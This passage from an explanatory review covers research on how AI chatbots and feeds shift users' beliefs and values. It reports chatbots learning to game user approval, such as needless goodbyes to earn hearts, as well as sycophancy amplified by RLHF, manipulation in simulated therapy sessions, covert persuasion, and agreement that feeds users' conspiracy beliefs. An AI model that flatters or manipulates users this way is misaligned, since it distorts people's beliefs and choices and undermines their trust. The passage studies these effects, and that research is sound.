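The episode does not show how much of the change came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also does not show whether users' preferences changed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might reduce empty flattery, but an assistant can also achieve long-term satisfaction by changing the user, as Alice's did.

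In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much training rewarded replies likely to receive a heart emoji from users. With real users, a small weight on this reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

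This is evidence that a chatbot can learn to game ordinary users' approval, although needless goodbyes are much milder than the manipulation in the simulated therapy sessions. Han and colleagues kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety throughout, which may partly explain the difference. They measured reactions, so their results cannot show whether anyone's preferences changed.

Other work suggests that people do reward some undesirable traits. Kirk and colleagues found that training on real people's ratings made a chatbot more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rated replies with these traits more highly, even after the researchers accounted for length, though they rewarded specific, tailored answers more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can strengthen such a bias. If raters favour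 agreement, the model trained to predict their ratings gives agreement higher scores, and training the chatbot against that model makes it agree more.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ratings that users had given to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that the user had acted against their own values or made a judgement that was not really theirs. People may therefore notice some kinds of harmful influence afterwards and miss others, and a false belief is especially hard to notice for the person who holds it.

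Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard model of human preferences, of the kind developers use in training, would encourage these responses. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them, selecting the replies the model scored highest did not make such responses much more or less common. Bias in raw user ratings therefore does not pass directly into every training process, but this preference model did not correct the problem either.

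Feedback can also shift a chatbot towards its users' views without changing those views. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained copies of the same models on simulated feedback from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The two copies of each model then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a smaller test, pooling feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%. Someone who reflected on their views with a chatbot trained on feedback from their own side might hear few objections, even if the chatbot had no incentive to change their views.

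### From a learnable incentive to a changed person

Simulations can show that an incentive to influence users is learnable. The recommender found a shift in preferences that raised its reward, though its training never described that shift, and the chatbot found the vulnerable 2% of users without being told who they were. These examples refute the claim that ordinary training methods are too weak to discover ways to influence users. Better methods would probably find such strategies more easily, provided the reward still favoured them.

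Simulations don't show how far real people would move, because the researchers decide how the simulated people change. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on people's beliefs about the world as well as their expectations about the feed. They use "preference" to mean whatever explains a person's next click, so a shift in preference could be a passing mood or a lasting change in values.

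Kirk and colleagues found limited evidence that some preferences are more stable. In 2023, their participants described how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still fitted. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, and wishes about chatbots are only a small part of what someone values. Still, a simulated user whose preferences move halfway around a circle in ten clicks is a poor guide to how quickly these people change.

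## Studies of real people: feeds, persuasion and AI as a thinking partner

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the closest test so far of AI-assisted reflection with real people. The researchers had 200 US adults think through other people's dilemmas, most of them with help from a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything. They then measured whether the conversation changed participants' value priorities, the relative weight they gave to different values.

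### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In each of the experiment's three phases, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice to the poster, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Each dilemma set the poster's own interests against their ties to other people. One poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Another was 18 and wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. The third was 23 and about to move out, although he paid half the household's rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

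Only the second phase involved AI. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 150 participants to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. They gave all three models the same instructions to help the reader reason, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them." The instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

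The questionnaire describes people with various goals and asks participants to rate how similar they are to each one, from 1 to 6. It is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which contrasts personal focus (openness to change, plus self-enhancement through achievement and power) with social focus (tradition and security, plus concern for others). The researchers adjusted for some people rating everything highly, then subtracted social focus from personal focus. The result measures which values somebody puts first rather than how much they care about values overall.

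Compared with the readers, participants moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after talking to Claude and 0.31 after talking to Gemini. These are small to medium effects (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), in the same range as those in earlier experiments that deliberately tried to change people's values. Most of the movement came from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement, or getting ahead. Their unadjusted scores for concern for others hardly fell.

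By the next task, which used a new dilemma and no AI, the difference between the chatbot users and the readers was close to zero (between −0.06 and 0.08 points). The chatbot users' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and roughly a third of the gap closed because the readers' own scores kept drifting towards personal focus.

Participants also rated the AI on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, which chance alone could produce. With 150 people, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but it found no evidence that users' opinions of an adviser reveal whether it has influenced them.

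The experiment did not reward the models for influencing people, and their instructions discouraged them from pushing. If the conversations did cause the shift, the models influenced people without any obvious incentive to do so.

### More influence, or just more thinking?

The chatbot users spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second phase than the readers did, and they had to send at least five messages. Perhaps the extra time and effort changed their priorities, and they would have shifted just as much by writing notes to themselves. The chatbots, unlike the fixed text, could also raise new considerations. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of the back-and-forth exchange from those of the additional reflection and time.

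Some of their other results bear on this but don't settle it. Participants' advice resembled what their own chatbot had written more than it resembled another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so people were using the AI's contributions in their reasoning. However, participants who borrowed more from their chatbot did not reliably shift their values more, and the number of words they received from it did not predict their shift either.

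All three models moved people in nearly the same direction. Rahman and colleagues think the most likely reason is that commercial models share a bias towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which other researchers have found in the models' outputs. This is plausible, but the three models also used the same prompt and dilemmas. Thinking for longer about whether a young man may leave home could lead people to sympathise with his ambitions even if the chatbot were unbiased.

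A change that is gone by the next task is a poor candidate for what somebody wants after reflecting well, although one could argue that a reflection target should capture it if extra thinking caused it. Whichever explanation is right, an AI that recorded people's priorities right after talking to them would record different priorities from one that waited. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

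The participants were also advising strangers. People making decisions about their own lives might be harder to influence, because they know more and have more to lose, or easier, because they would talk for longer, disclose more and come back repeatedly. Nobody knows whether many small temporary shifts would add up over the months that the nurse spends with her adviser. The researchers did not score which option each participant recommended, so the study does not show that the shift in values changed anyone's advice.

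### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to move their rating in a particular direction. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

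The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the leniency group, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. In the strictness group, it rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later, although only 26 of the returning participants were in this group. The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Average ratings of the four comparison acts hardly changed.

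A problem with this design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way anyway because of regression to the mean. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance, so the next one is likely to be lower. This effect would not show up in the overall average for the comparison acts, because high ratings would fall while low ones rose.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the comparison ratings that started above 5 from those that started below. Neither group changed significantly in the first few minutes, which suggests that the chatbot had an immediate effect. Over the following two weeks, the high comparison ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered barely changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the high comparison ratings and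 the ratings the chatbot had lowered also narrowed, so part of the two-week change would probably have happened without the chatbot.

The comparison conversations were also about unrelated topics, so the study cannot rule out that five minutes of balanced discussion about the manager and his relative would have made people's ratings more moderate too.

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, because somebody can realise that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

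The paper's title refers to moral values, but the participants judged particular acts. Their views on how much punishment the acts deserved changed much less consistently. The focus on particular acts may be why the effect seems to have outlasted the one that Rahman and colleagues found. Teng's participants judged the same eight acts again, whereas Rahman's answered general questions about their values after reading about a new dilemma. A person could keep a changed opinion of the manager while their broader priorities returned to what they were before. Teng's chatbot also argued for a position, which Rahman's chatbots had instructions not to do.

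### Changing what people believe

Much larger studies have tested whether AI can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a follow-up on conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

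Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. People therefore seem to have changed their opinions mainly because of what they heard about the issue.

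The same study also tested a system with a direct incentive to change people's minds. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would shift someone's opinion, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. For the open-source models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. The method made a small model roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. This is better evidence than a simulation can give that selecting replies for attitude change shifts real people's attitudes more. However, the researchers created the incentive deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chatbot training creates one.

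*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate.

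Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This follow-up was not preregistered, but it covered a much longer period than the others.

These results are stronger evidence of changes in beliefs than in values. Someone who comes to support a policy after hearing what it would do may care about the same things as before. If the information is accurate, this is the kind of change that reflection is meant to produce. But an adviser that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, mostly for one side, can also change a person's conclusion without changing their values, and the person has little chance of checking the claims.

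Many people would welcome some of the changes AI makes to beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello's group in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. So how long a change lasts doesn't show whether it was an improvement. These two cases differ in whether the new beliefs are true, but we can't apply that test when an AI changes how much somebody cares about their career.

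### Feeds on X, Facebook and Instagram

Studies of social media feeds measure systems that people already use, whereas participants in persuasion experiments are paid to have a conversation they might never have sought out. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X in the summer of 2023 to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 of them completed a final survey.

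Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also used X more. Their party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change, so the algorithm seems to have affected opinions about current events more than political identity.

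Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. These results help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, found no detectable change in political attitudes. That experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, so it tested only the effect of removing the algorithm. The platforms may also differ in what they promote, and opinions about current events may be easier to shift than the polarisation that earlier studies focused on.

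The asymmetry could also be due to differences between the people who started on each feed. The algorithmic feed was the default, and only 24% of participants were using the chronological feed when the study began. Those people may have been more open than the others to influence from a feed they were not used to.

If the effect does persist, researchers cannot measure the natural shift just by turning an AI off and watching. On X, they would have been watching a person who still followed the accounts the algorithm had recommended.

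In the X experiment, engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but the political change could have been a side effect of promoting whatever posts held people's attention. The experiment does not show that the algorithm changed people's opinions as a way to keep them engaged, whereas the simulated recommender increased engagement by shifting preferences.

### What chatbot conversations reveal

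There is less evidence about ordinary chatbot use. Sharma and colleagues, who analysed the user ratings discussed earlier, also examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to flag the same risks to beliefs, value judgements and actions. A conversation put value judgements at risk when the user left moral questions to the AI, such as whether they were a good person.

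Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers note that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). People are therefore most exposed when they ask about the kind of personal decisions that AI-assisted reflection would involve.

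The AI distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. In some conversations, it agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy, and the user's suspicions grew more elaborate with each reply. A chatbot can therefore change people a good deal by reinforcing their existing views, without introducing any of its own.

These figures mostly measure risk, because a transcript rarely shows what the user would have thought without the AI. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements.

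This does not contradict the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured, because a change of 0.4 points on a questionnaire would not show up in a transcript. Sharma and colleagues also stress that users may regret something and never come back to say so.
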